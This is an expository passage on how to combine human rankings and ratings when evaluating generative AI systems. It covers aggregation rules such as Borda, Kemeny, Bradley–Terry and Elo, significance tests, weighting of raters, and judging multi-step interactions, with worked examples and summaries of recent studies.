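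When GPT-4o played the participants and ranked the same conversations, the mean tau between its rankings and the real participants' rankings was 0.22. The fair benchmark for this figure is 0.57 rather than 1.

Zhao and colleagues measured self-consistency more directly by showing each expert 30 pairs of paintings a second time, with at least ten other pairs in between. Individual experts gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. A study of generative systems can measure this with little extra work by repeating a few items.

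### Rankings against ratings

The main argument for comparing outputs is that people use rating scales differently. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. Scores of 1 or 5 made up 10% of one expert's ratings and 81% of another's. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, because three groups of experts each judged a different set. But the experts evidently still used the scale differently, even though the researchers had shown them all reference paintings for each score beforehand. A comparison avoids the problem, because a strict judge and a generous one can both say that A is better than B.

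Zhao and colleagues had each group of five experts judge 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. The researchers then turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and compared it with the group's ranking.

When experts judged paintings in pairs, their individual rankings placed a painting an average of 5.38 places from its position in the group's ranking, compared with 6.64 places when they gave ratings. This distance also varied less from expert to expert with pairwise judgments, with a standard deviation of 0.99 compared with 1.34 for ratings. The pairwise results therefore depended somewhat less on which experts took part.

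The pairwise method produced 45,900 judgments, far more than the 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the method kept its advantage when they used equal numbers of judgments, so the extra data can't fully explain that advantage.

Two other features of the study may have helped the pairwise method. The experts always did the ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have had some effect. A five-point scale is also coarse for 50 paintings, since many must share a score. A 0-to-100 scale, like the one in *PRISM-X*, might have done better. The experts were judging the beauty of existing paintings, and people may differ less in how they use the scale when they judge whether an output followed an instruction.

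To get this advantage, the experts spent about 108 hours on the pairwise judgments, compared with about 7 on the ratings. For a small set of outputs, a full ranking is a faster way to get comparisons, since it orders every pair at once.

Unlike rankings, ratings can show that every output failed, or that a system did better on one task than on another. In the *LegoUI* study, Bolt came third of five on average ratings of intent alignment for both the dashboard and portfolio prompts. But it scored 3.07 out of 5 for the dashboard and 3.93 for the portfolio, so it apparently did much better on the portfolio. In *PRISM-X*, even the best-liked model averaged only 65 out of 100.

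In *PRISM-X*, ratings also separated the two best models at the usual 5% threshold, while rankings did not. The ratings gave a p-value of 0.035, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 3.5% of the time if the two models were equally good. For the rankings, the p-value was 0.31 when Kirk and colleagues counted only first places and 0.075 when they used the full rankings. Much of the gap between ratings and rankings therefore seems to come from ignoring the second, third and fourth places.

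Ratings depend partly on the other outputs on the screen. When one of the four models in *PRISM-X* failed to produce a first reply, people rated the working models about 1.7 points higher, more than the 1.46-point gap between the two best models.

The two kinds of question have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to ask both. Zhao and colleagues used the pairwise judgments to order the paintings, and used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to tie that order to the five-point scale. A study with only a handful of outputs can more simply ask participants to rank them and then mark which ones they would accept. For the dinner invitations, this would take each colleague a few seconds and show whether the winner was good enough to send.

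## How many people's rankings become one order

The six colleagues' combined order for the four dinner invitations is A, B, C, D by mean rank. Other ways of combining rankings can give a different order. The methods are easier to compare when each system has its own column showing the place each person gave it.

| Participant | Ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | ABCD | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
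| P2 | ACBD | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| P3 | BACD | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| P4 | ABDC | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| P5 | BCAD | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| P6 | CABD | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 10 | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| Mean rank | | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.83 |

Every participant assigns the ranks 1 to 4, so the four systems' mean ranks always average 2.5. One system's mean rank can improve only if another's gets worse.

### The Borda count

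The *Borda count* is a voting rule that gives each system points for its place in each person's ranking and adds them up. With four systems, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place none. System A gets 14 points in total, B 12, C 9 and D 1.

This is the same order as before. A system gets 4 points minus its place from each person, so its points from six people are 24 minus its total in the table. A lower mean rank therefore always means a higher Borda count.

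A system's points also count the times a participant ranked it above another system, because a system in first place beats three others, a system in second place beats two, and so on. A's 14 points mean that participants put it above another system 14 times out of a possible 18. Beating D, which nearly everyone disliked, earns A as much as beating B.

### The Kemeny order

Another approach is to look for the order that contradicts the participants least often. For the invitations, the pairs came out as follows.

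| Pair | People who put the first one higher | People who put the second one higher |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 |
| A and D | 6 | 0 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |
| B and D | 6 | 0 |
| C and D | 5 | 1 |

The order ABCD contradicts two people on A and B, two on A and C, two on B and C, and one on C and D. That makes 7 disagreements out of 36 judgments. The order BACD would have 9, because four people instead of two would disagree with it on A and B. ABCD follows the majority on every pair, so no order can have fewer than 7 disagreements. The order with the fewest disagreements is called the *Kemeny order*.

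Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways and ten in 3.6 million. A computer can still check that many, but with more systems it soon becomes impossible to check every order. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, use a closely related rule and note that finding the best order is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set. Most ranking studies compare too few systems for this to matter.

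Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, tested whether the choice of rule matters. Six language models ranked one another's answers, and the researchers combined these rankings by several rules and compared the results with a leaderboard based on human votes. On a set of general questions, the Kemeny order had an average correlation of 0.367 with the human ranking, compared with 0.302 for the Borda count. But the correlations varied enormously from question to question, and on a second measure, a different rule agreed slightly better with the human ranking than Kemeny did. Moreover, the judges were AI models, so this is weak evidence for choosing the Kemeny order in a study with human raters.

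### Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

The mean rank, the Borda count and the Kemeny order summarise the rankings people gave. A statistical model also estimates how likely another person is to prefer A to B.

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each system a positive number, its worth. The probability that a person puts system i above system j is

P(i above j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j),

where w_i and w_j are the two worths. Suppose A, B, C and D have worths of 4, 2, 1 and 1. A then beats B with a probability of 4/6, or 67%, and beats C with a probability of 4/5, or 80%. C and D are level. Multiplying all four worths by ten would change nothing, because only their ratios matter.

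OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT used the same formula in another form. If r is the natural logarithm of a system's worth w, then w_i / (w_i + w_j) equals σ(r_i − r_j).

To fit the model, a computer looks for the worths that make the observed choices most probable. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, describe a simple method by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. It starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each worth with

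(wins of i) / Σ_j [(comparisons of i and j) / (w_i + w_j)]

until the worths settle down.

When the six rankings of invitations are split into 36 pairs, the fitted worths are about 31.5 for A, 20 for B, 10.3 for C and 1 for D. These worths give A a 61% chance of beating B and a 75% chance of beating C, although A actually beat each of them in four of the six rankings (67%). The model has only one number per system, so it can't match the results for every pair, but it does match each system's total number of wins exactly.

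When people have compared every pair equally often, as they do in full rankings, the model gives the same order as the Borda count. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. At the best fit, the model's predicted number of wins for each system equals the system's actual number of wins. A system with a higher worth also has more predicted wins, so sorting by worth gives the same order as sorting by wins.

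*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) shows how much detail a Bradley-Terry fit leaves out. If the data contain one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, reversing all three leaves every system with the same number of wins, so the fitted worths don't change.

The two methods can differ when people compare some pairs more often than others. On a voting site, one system may be compared mostly with weak opponents and win often as a result. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this by giving a system a higher worth for the same number of wins if its opponents were stronger.

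The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the idea to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The chance of picking a system is its worth divided by the total worth of everything still available. With worths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ranking ABCD has the probability

4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 0.125.

The total worth is 8 at the start, 4 after A is removed and 2 after B is also removed. Last place involves no choice because only one system remains. The same method gives BACD a probability of 0.083 and DCBA a probability of 0.006. If all four systems were equally good, each of the 24 orders would have a probability of 0.042.

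In practice, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce often give similar results. Grishina's team used both to rank 14 recommendation algorithms, treating 89 datasets as the raters. Kendall's tau between the combined ranking and each dataset's own ranking averaged 0.567 for Bradley–Terry and 0.558 for Plackett–Luce.

Both models give a system the same worth for everybody, which is a more serious limitation for research on intent. If P6 wants a warm invitation and P1 wants a clear one, C may be worth more to P6 than to P1. As Zhang and Chen point out, Plackett–Luce does not account for differences between raters. They instead look for the order that agrees with as many of the raters' pairwise judgments as possible, and their method allows some raters to have much stronger or steadier preferences than others. But their proof that it finds the right order assumes that every rater is more likely than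 not to put the better of any two systems first, which doesn't hold when people want opposite things.

### Elo scores

Leaderboards often report *Elo scores*, which come from chess. They are usually Bradley–Terry worths on a different scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses the conversion

Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × ln w.

A system with ten times the worth of another is therefore 400 points ahead and should win about 91% of the time. A system with twice the worth, like A against B in the example above, is 120 points ahead.

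The original chess method doesn't fit all the results at once. It updates the two players' scores after each game:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. The order of the votes can change which system leads. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins one vote against the other. A finishes behind B, on about 1498.5, if it wins the first vote, and ahead of B, on about 1501.5, if it wins the second.

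*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that each Elo update is a single step towards the Bradley–Terry fit, based on one vote. Updating after each result suits chess players, whose ability changes over the years. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so it is better to fit all the votes together, which makes their order irrelevant.

### When the rules disagree

Every rule gives the order A, B, C, D for the dinner invitations, but it is easy to find data on which the rules disagree. Suppose three people rank three systems ABC and two people rank them BCA.

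| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | B |
| Number of first places | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Opponents beaten by a majority | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Plackett–Luce worth | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.15 | B |
| Mean rank without C | 1.4 | 1.6 | – | A |

The mean rank puts B first, although three of the five people prefer A to B. The Kemeny order, ABC, puts A first and has 4 disagreements.

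Removing C from the study makes A the winner by mean rank as well, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. With C included, the two people who prefer B rank A third, because they also put C above A. The three who prefer A put B second, so B never ranks lower than second.

Some people will think B deserves to win because everyone ranked B first or second. The last two people also put C between B and A, which might mean they disliked A a lot. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart B and A are, so it might only mean that the study happened to include something that fell between them.

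*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. That may suit a company that has to buy one chatbot for all its staff. But counting the people who ranked system A above system B is a more direct way to tell whether A follows people's intent better than B does.

The Plackett–Luce worths in the table also fit the data badly, because the model uses one set of worths to describe two groups. The worths imply that B comes first 53% of the time, but only 40% of people put it first.

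The Kemeny order has the same problem. If four people say ABC, three say BCA and two say CAB, the Kemeny order is ABC, which puts A above C. Without B, C beats A by five votes to four. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule for combining rankings can fully avoid this kind of dependence on other options only by giving up something more basic, such as respect for unanimous preferences or the requirement that no one person decides everything.

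In practice, these conflicts may be mild when people broadly agree. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking methods on simulated tasks whose rankings varied around one true order. Elo reliably recovered that order, despite its known theoretical weaknesses. But on real results from Atari games, a newer method based on pairwise disagreements did significantly better.

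A single order can also hide a divided group. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two invented groups of people who rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% rank them abcdef and 40% rank them fedcba. In the second, opinions vary much more, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and everyone puts f fourth.

In both groups, each model beats every model after it in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. The pairwise counts are identical, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the order abcdef both times. The mean ranks are identical too, with f at 4.0 in each group. Everyone in the second group who tries the top three models will find their favourite among them, but 40% of the first group will find only the three they like least.

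Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different standard for leaderboards. For any number k, no more than about one person in k should prefer the same lower-ranked model to every model in the top k. The order abcdef fails this test in the first group, because 40% of people prefer f to a, b and c, and the limit for a top three is 33%. Their method comes provably close to the standard, and it did better than the Bradley–Terry ranking on data derived from real Arena votes.

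Researchers with full rankings can spot a split like this by looking at the individual rankings before combining them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal what types of rater a group contains, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three outputs.

### The Friedman test

Even if all four systems were equally good, six people would rarely give them identical mean ranks. The *Friedman test* estimates how likely differences at least this large would be if every participant had ranked the systems at random.

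With random rankings, each system's places would add up to 15 on average, since six people would give it an average place of 2.5. The actual totals were 10, 12, 15 and 23. They differ from 15 by −5, −3, 0 and 8, and the squares of these differences add up to 25 + 9 + 0 + 64 = 98. The test statistic is

12 / (n × m × (m + 1)) × 98,

where n is the number of people and m the number of systems. With n = 6 and m = 4, the fraction is 12/120, and the statistic is 9.8. (Dividing it by its largest possible value gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement.)

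If the rankings were random, the statistic would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with m − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, and a value of 9.8 or more would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). The approximation is less accurate for a group this small, but the exact p-value from tables is also below the usual 5% threshold.

The significant result shows that the rankings are unlikely to be random, but it doesn't show which systems differ. D accounts for 64 of the 98. Without D, the same six people's rankings of A, B and C give a statistic of 1.33 and a p-value of 0.51. The study has good evidence that D is worse than the others and hardly any that A is the best. Only four of the six people put A above B, and six coin tosses will often split four to two.

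### How other systems affect a test of A against B

After a significant Friedman test, researchers usually want to know which pairs of systems differ. A common follow-up is the mean-rank test, which calls two systems different if the gap between their mean ranks is at least

z* × √(m(m + 1) / 6n).

Here z* is a cut-off that becomes stricter as the number of pairs grows. The mean ranks of A and B depend on where people put C and D, so the test does too.

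*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows how misleading such tests can be. The paper is about algorithms tested on many datasets, but the mathematics is the same if people take the place of the datasets. In one example, A beats B on ten datasets and B beats A on the other ten. A direct test finds no difference between them, with a p-value of 1. When three more algorithms are added to the comparison, the mean ranks of A and B are 1.5 places apart. The threshold is about 1.4, so the mean-rank test now finds a significant difference.

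Including other systems can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation with 20 datasets, B was usually better than A. A test comparing the two directly detected this 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detected it only 4.6% of the time when the study also included three far better algorithms. Those three had no meaningful effect on the gap between A's and B's mean ranks, but the gap required for significance rises with the number of systems.

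Benavoli and colleagues also showed this with real data. They compared the same two classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, as part of ten different sets of four. The mean-rank test found a significant difference between the two in seven sets but not in the other three, although the two classifiers' results were the same each time.

Their most worrying case for ranking studies is a researcher who enters a new system along with several weaker versions of it, as researchers often do to show what each part of a system contributes. Suppose 20 people rank a new system, three weaker versions of it and an older rival, and they split evenly over whether the new system or the rival is better. The ten who prefer the rival put it first and the new system second. The other ten put the new system first, its weaker versions next and the rival last. The new system's mean rank is 1.5 and the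 rival's is 3.0. The gap is again 1.5, which is enough for the new system to win significantly even though people were evenly split between the two.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing the two systems directly, with either the sign test, which counts only how often each system beat the other, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each difference. Researchers who test several pairs still have to correct for the number of tests.

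The Wilcoxon test needs care with ranking data because the difference between two systems' places can depend on which other systems are ranked. If someone ranks the systems BCA, B and A are two places apart only because C is between them. Benavoli's team applied the test to accuracy scores, where the difference between two algorithms doesn't depend on a third. Researchers who have only rankings should therefore use the sign test or collect ratings as well.

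Entering extra versions of a system can also help it through luck. Hays and colleagues studied what happens when a company submits identical copies of a model to a voting site. Each copy collects its own votes, and the company benefits from whichever copy is luckiest. In simulations based on Arena data, one additional copy moved some models up by around eight places on average on specialised leaderboards with fewer than 30 votes per pair, where luck matters more. Most ranking studies have fewer than 30 people. A researcher who enters five versions of a system and reports the best one has the same advantage.

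Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict the company's order, the models involved all get the lowest score among them. In the simulations, this removed nearly all the benefit of submitting copies. A researcher can do something similar by naming the main version of the system before collecting rankings.

### Giving some raters more weight

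The methods so far count everyone equally, including someone who clicks through the study without reading anything. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to deal with this. Their model, BBQ, gives each rater a quality q between 0 and 1. With probability q the rater makes a real judgment, and otherwise they toss a coin:

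P(rater puts i above j) = q × w_i / (w_i + w_j) + (1 − q) × 1/2.

If A has a worth of 4 and B a worth of 2, a rater with a quality of 1 chooses A 67% of the time. A rater with a quality of 0.5 chooses A 58% of the time, and a rater with a quality of 0 chooses A 50% of the time.

Nobody knows the qualities beforehand, so the method estimates them together with the worths. It starts with a guess for both, then calculates how likely each vote is to be a real judgment. It uses these probabilities as weights to update the worths and qualities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The model is Bayesian, so it also starts with mild assumptions about likely values, which keep the estimates from becoming extreme when a rater has cast only a few votes.

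BBQ was tested on several data sets, including one in which people compared images from 28 compression systems. That test used 10,000 random samples of the raters to measure how often each method ranked the official contest winner first. Among raters who had not passed checks of their eyesight and screens, BBQ did so in 61% of samples, compared with 24% for a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that does not account for rater quality. Among raters who had passed, both methods did so in about 99% of samples or more.

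BBQ's improvement over the simpler model was mainly in finding the winner. Over the whole order, Kendall's tau with the official ranking was 0.843 for BBQ and 0.837 for the simpler model, even among the unscreened raters. BBQ also needs several raters with many votes each to separate good raters from bad ones, so it would be of little use with six colleagues who each rank four invitations.

Aczel and Theis disclose a commercial interest in the result. They worked for Mabyduck, which sells ranking and rater-quality evaluation based on Bradley–Terry models. Mabyduck also paid for the study of the 28 compression systems, where BBQ had its largest advantage. The data are public, but a test by people with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

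The main objection to such weights is that a rater with unusual wishes can look like a careless one. BBQ uses how well a vote fits the current worths to estimate whether it was a real judgment. If a rater has a quality of 0.5 and A and B have worths of 4 and 2, a vote for A has a 57% chance of counting as real, and a vote for B only 40%. A person who keeps voting against the majority therefore loses influence, even if their votes are sincere.

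Aczel and colleagues report that raters with higher estimated quality agreed more with the final ranking, with correlations of 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones. They regard this as support for the method, but the method estimates quality from agreement, so a strong correlation is expected and can't show that low-scoring raters were careless.

In the dinner example, P5 and P6 agree with the group's order on only four of six pairs, fewer than anyone else, so a model of this kind would tend to treat them as the least reliable. Yet P6 may have read all four invitations closely and chosen C for its warm tone. The problem is smaller in image compression, where everyone presumably wants a picture that looks good and close to the original.

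Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found evidence that this happens with real raters. They tested three methods of detecting careless or dishonest raters on two data sets in which earlier researchers had identified such raters. One contained judgments by 123 people about harmful language, and the other survey answers from 207 online workers. The methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of the careless ones. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, although 15% and 19% of the raters in the two data sets were careless or dishonest.

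Fleisig's team also found that most of these raters gave answers much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many detection methods assume they will answer randomly. This difference may matter less in a ranking study with shuffled outputs, because if someone always picks the output on the left, their choices of system will look random.

*am-ELO* goes further than BBQ. Liu and colleagues estimate an ability score for every rater, and they also suggest warning or excluding raters with low scores and paying the others according to their scores. Since a high score means agreement with the overall ranking, raters would have a reason to guess what the majority will say, which would be a serious problem in a study of what individual users meant.

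One answer to the objection is to model the disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows different groups of raters to have different right answers. In its simulations, 80% of raters belonged to a majority and 20% to a minority that disagreed with it on some items. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods got worse at recovering the minority's answers, whereas NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each rater's competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method. But NUTMEG needs each rater's group as an input, and researchers may not know the relevant groups. They might know participants' ages, for example, but not which participants wanted a warm invitation.

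*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) offers a similar defence for a system that rates fact-checking notes on social media. Its model has a separate term for ideology, so raters' weights don't fall when they disagree on ideological grounds. An expert who spots an error that most raters missed should gain weight once others come to agree. This can work for facts, which other people can check, but P6 wanted a warm invitation and the others wanted something else. They were all right about what they wanted, so the others have no reason to come to agree with P6's ranking.

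Researchers can look for carelessness without comparing raters with each other. They can show a few items twice, as Zhao and colleagues did with the Chinese paintings, or check whether someone ranked four long texts in ten seconds. A rater with unusual preferences will usually pass both checks. Researchers who still want to use weights can publish both the weighted and unweighted orders. If the winner changes, they should ask the raters who lost influence what they had wanted.

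## Combining rankings across the steps of an interaction

In the dinner example, each colleague judged one invitation from each system. In practice, someone who gets an invitation they don't quite like will ask for changes. A *step* is one instruction in an interaction like this, together with the system's output in response. Chatbot researchers usually call it a turn.

When an interaction has several steps, researchers can have participants rank different systems' outputs at the same step to learn which system serves people best over a whole session. They can also have participants rank a single system's successive outputs to learn whether those outputs get closer to what the user wants.

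### From several steps to one order of systems

Suppose P2 keeps working with systems A, B and C, asking each for an invitation, then a shorter version, and then an extra line about dietary requirements. P2 ranks the three outputs after each step.

| System | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |

A and B tie when their rankings are averaged over the steps. But on the last step alone, B ranks first and A ranks last, behind a system that had been the worst until then.

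Averaging gives every step the same weight, which makes sense if each output is useful on its own, as when someone asks a chatbot three unrelated questions. But P2 will send only one invitation, so if the earlier versions were just drafts, the last step matters most. Using only the last step, however, makes the result depend on a single judgment. If A dropped the date while adding the line about diets, that one error makes it the worst system, even though P2 liked its invitation best after the first two steps.

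A researcher can compromise by giving later steps more weight. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, A's weighted average is 2.00, B's is 1.50 and C's is 2.50. In this example, B beats A when the last step's weight is greater than the average of the other two weights, and A beats B when it is smaller. Since the winner depends on the weights, the researcher should choose them before seeing the rankings.

The researcher could also ask P2 to rank the three whole sessions at the end. P2 can then consider things that don't show up at any one step, such as which system needed the least explaining. This ranking can't be calculated from the table, because P2 might put A last for losing the date or first for getting close so quickly. The researcher won't know how P2 weighed the steps, and other participants may weigh them differently.

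*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares these approaches for chatbots. Judging every reply encourages people to notice small differences and is good at detecting changes in a model's performance during a conversation. Judging whole conversations tends to work best when differences emerge only after several turns, such as differences in average reply length, because people may not mind one long reply but might be bothered by ten in a row.

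Pooling rankings from sessions of different lengths also gives more weight to people who take more steps. Suppose P2 stops after two steps and prefers A both times, while P5 continues for eight steps and prefers B every time. B wins eight to two if the researcher pools all the steps, but the result is a tie if the researcher counts each person's overall favourite. Averaging within each person first is usually safer, since eight rankings from P5 are weaker evidence than rankings from eight people.

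### Why later steps are hard to compare

At step 1, P2 can give all three systems the same instruction. After that, P2's requests depend on what each system has produced, so a system that does well early on may face harder requests later. If A's invitation is nearly right, P2 might ask A to add a map, while B still has to correct the date and C has to take out some jokes. If P2 then ranks the outputs by how well each system did what P2 had just asked, B could come first for correcting the date and A last for drawing a poor map, even if A's invitation is still the best of the three.

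P2 could instead rank the invitations at each step by how close they now are to what P2 wants. This makes the outputs easier to compare, but each ranking reflects every step so far. If A makes a mistake at step 1 and never corrects it, an average over the steps counts the same mistake three times. P2's intent may also change during the interaction, and in different directions with different systems.

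The choice between first replies was the cleanest comparison in *PRISM-X* because the conversations diverged afterward. To compare later steps as well, researchers can write all the follow-up instructions in advance and give the same ones to every system. But an instruction written in advance may not fit every system's reply. For example, "fewer jokes" makes no sense as a follow-up to an invitation that has no jokes.

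A more flexible solution is to have the systems continue the same conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* describes a design in which a person chats with what looks like one chatbot and, after each message, chooses between two replies, one from each of two models. Both models answer the same message, so the comparison is fair at every step. However, each model has to continue a conversation that the other may have partly written, so the method can't show where either model would have led the user on its own, or whether it would have recovered from its own mistakes.

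*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large data set of conversations that mix text and pictures, built from 15,604 opening questions. AI agents played both the user and the assistant. At each step, the researchers typically kept one to three follow-up questions and two to four answers to each, so the conversations branched. Answers to the same question therefore shared the same history.

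The data set supports comparisons between answers at a given step that follow an identical conversation, and between whole conversations that share only the opening question. Chen and colleagues employed 30 full-time outside raters to make the judgments. AI agents had written the users' messages, so the judgments could not be checked against a real user's intent.

### Good steps and good sessions

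The raters in *INTERMT* scored each step on four qualities, such as how well the pictures matched the text. They then scored the whole conversation on five others, including whether the system took earlier messages into account and whether it completed the crucial steps in a sensible order.

The guidelines for raters illustrate the difference with a lesson on drawing a cat. The learner should sketch the outline, refine the face, adjust the proportions and then add colour. Clear, well-illustrated advice on colouring is no use to someone who hasn't drawn the outline yet. Chen and colleagues report that systems could give plausible, high-scoring answers at individual steps and still drift in style or leave out key steps over a longer conversation. Averaging the scores across steps would make such a system look better than it was.

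Raters agreed with each other about as often on whole conversations as on single steps. Before the researchers introduced written explanations, agreement was 80.6% to 83.7% for the five conversation-level qualities and 82.8% to 86.3% for the four step-level ones. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single steps and markedly less often on whole conversations.

Chen and colleagues also trained models to predict the raters' preferences. Models trained on judgments of single steps could partly predict judgments of whole conversations, but models trained on whole conversations were better at predicting judgments of single steps. The researchers suggest that people's overall preferences are more stable and that their preferences at a single step depend more on context. Models trained on early steps could also predict preferences at later steps, but less well the further ahead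 they predicted.

These results suggest that the two kinds of judgment overlap but can't replace each other. But they concern what a model can learn from many raters, not how one person's judgments combine across steps. To study that, a researcher could have people rank the systems after each step and again at the end, then use Kendall's tau to compare each person's final ranking with the order of the systems by their mean rank across the steps. If the two usually matched, researchers could collect just one of them.

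### Ten attempts at the same picture

Ranking one system's successive outputs can show whether further steps bring the output closer to the user's intent. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025) asked 20 university students to reproduce pictures with an image generator. Each student made exactly ten attempts at each of ten target pictures, for a total of 2,000 prompts across all students. After every attempt, the student compared the result with the target and edited the prompt.

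The targets showed an astronaut, a cat, a man, a robot or a woman. Trinh and colleagues had made them with Stable Diffusion 3, the generator the students used, and with the same settings. These included the seed, a number that determines the generator's initial random noise. With a fixed seed, the same prompt gives the same picture, so the differences among a student's ten pictures came from the wording of the prompts.

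For half of the targets, the screen showed a similarity score after each attempt, a program's estimate of how closely the picture resembled the target. The score was green if it had improved since the previous attempt and red if it had got worse. A panel showed the student's best prompt and score so far. The researchers tested four programs for calculating the score and assigned five students to each. Showing the score made no significant difference to how close the students got to the target.

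Afterwards, the students ranked their ten pictures for each target by dragging them into order from most to least similar, while the target stayed visible above them. The study took about an hour on average, which leaves at most 36 seconds per attempt, so the students probably didn't spend long on each ranking.

Trinh and colleagues then counted how often each attempt was ranked first. Their counts cover 150 of the 200 rankings, probably because they had dropped the five students who used ImageHash, a program whose scores agreed poorly with the students' rankings. The table also gives each attempt's average similarity score compared with the tenth attempt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

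| Attempt | Times ranked first | Similarity compared with attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.053 |
| 2 | 9 | −0.046 |
| 3 | 9 | −0.032 |
| 4 | 7 | −0.025 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.025 |
| 6 | 11 | −0.023 |
| 7 | 13 | −0.018 |
| 8 | 14 | −0.007 |
| 9 | 21 | −0.001 |
| 10 | 44 | 0 |

If every attempt had the same chance of being the favourite, each would come first about 15 times. A chi-square test measures how far the counts depart from this by squaring the difference between each attempt's actual and expected counts, dividing by the expected count, and adding up the ten results. The total is 71.2, which would almost never happen by chance (p < 0.001). Trinh and colleagues conclude that students mostly favoured pictures from their last two attempts and that repeated prompting makes people feel they are getting closer.

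The last two attempts account for 65 of the 150 first choices (43%), so most favourites came from the first eight. The tenth attempt alone contributes 56.1 of the chi-square value of 71.2. Without it, 106 first choices remain for nine attempts, or about 11.8 each, and the chi-square value drops to about 11.3 (8 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.18). First choices among the first nine attempts therefore don't differ clearly from an even spread.

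That test ignores the order of the attempts. A test for a steady rise finds one across the first nine (p ≈ 0.02), but the result depends heavily on the ninth attempt, and there is no clear trend among the first eight (p ≈ 0.31). All these p-values are also calculated as if the 150 choices were independent, although each student made ten, so the evidence for a rise is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests.

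The student's favourite picture was not the last one in 106 of 150 cases (71%), so a study that kept only the final output of each session would usually have missed it. When an attempt had a better similarity score than expected, the next one tended to score slightly worse than expected. Users therefore have good reason to keep earlier versions.

The study reports only how often each attempt was ranked first, not its mean rank, so the tenth attempt may also have come near the bottom in many rankings.

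### Whether people favour their latest effort

Trinh and colleagues found that after the sixth attempt, the similarity scores no longer differed significantly from those of the tenth, and they describe this as a plateau. The scores levelled off more gradually than "plateau" suggests. On average, the sixth attempt scored 0.023 below the tenth, so about 43% of the total improvement came after the sixth attempt. The scores became almost flat only at the end, with a difference of 0.001 between the ninth and tenth attempts.

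Yet the students ranked the tenth attempt first 44 times and the ninth only 21 times. If both had been equally likely to win, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The students knew that the tenth attempt was their last, and they may have favoured it because they wanted to believe that their work had paid off. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed number of attempts may have biased the choices among later pictures.

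The students may also have seen improvements that the programs did not detect. The three programs in the final analysis correlated only moderately with the students' rankings (0.53 to 0.69). For example, a student who had worked on a picture of a robot might care most about its posture, while the program gave more weight to colours.

Alternatively, some students may have reused their best prompt for the tenth and final attempt. With a fixed seed, this would have produced an identical picture, and they could have ranked either copy first. But if many had done so, the average similarity score should have risen noticeably at that attempt, and it didn't.

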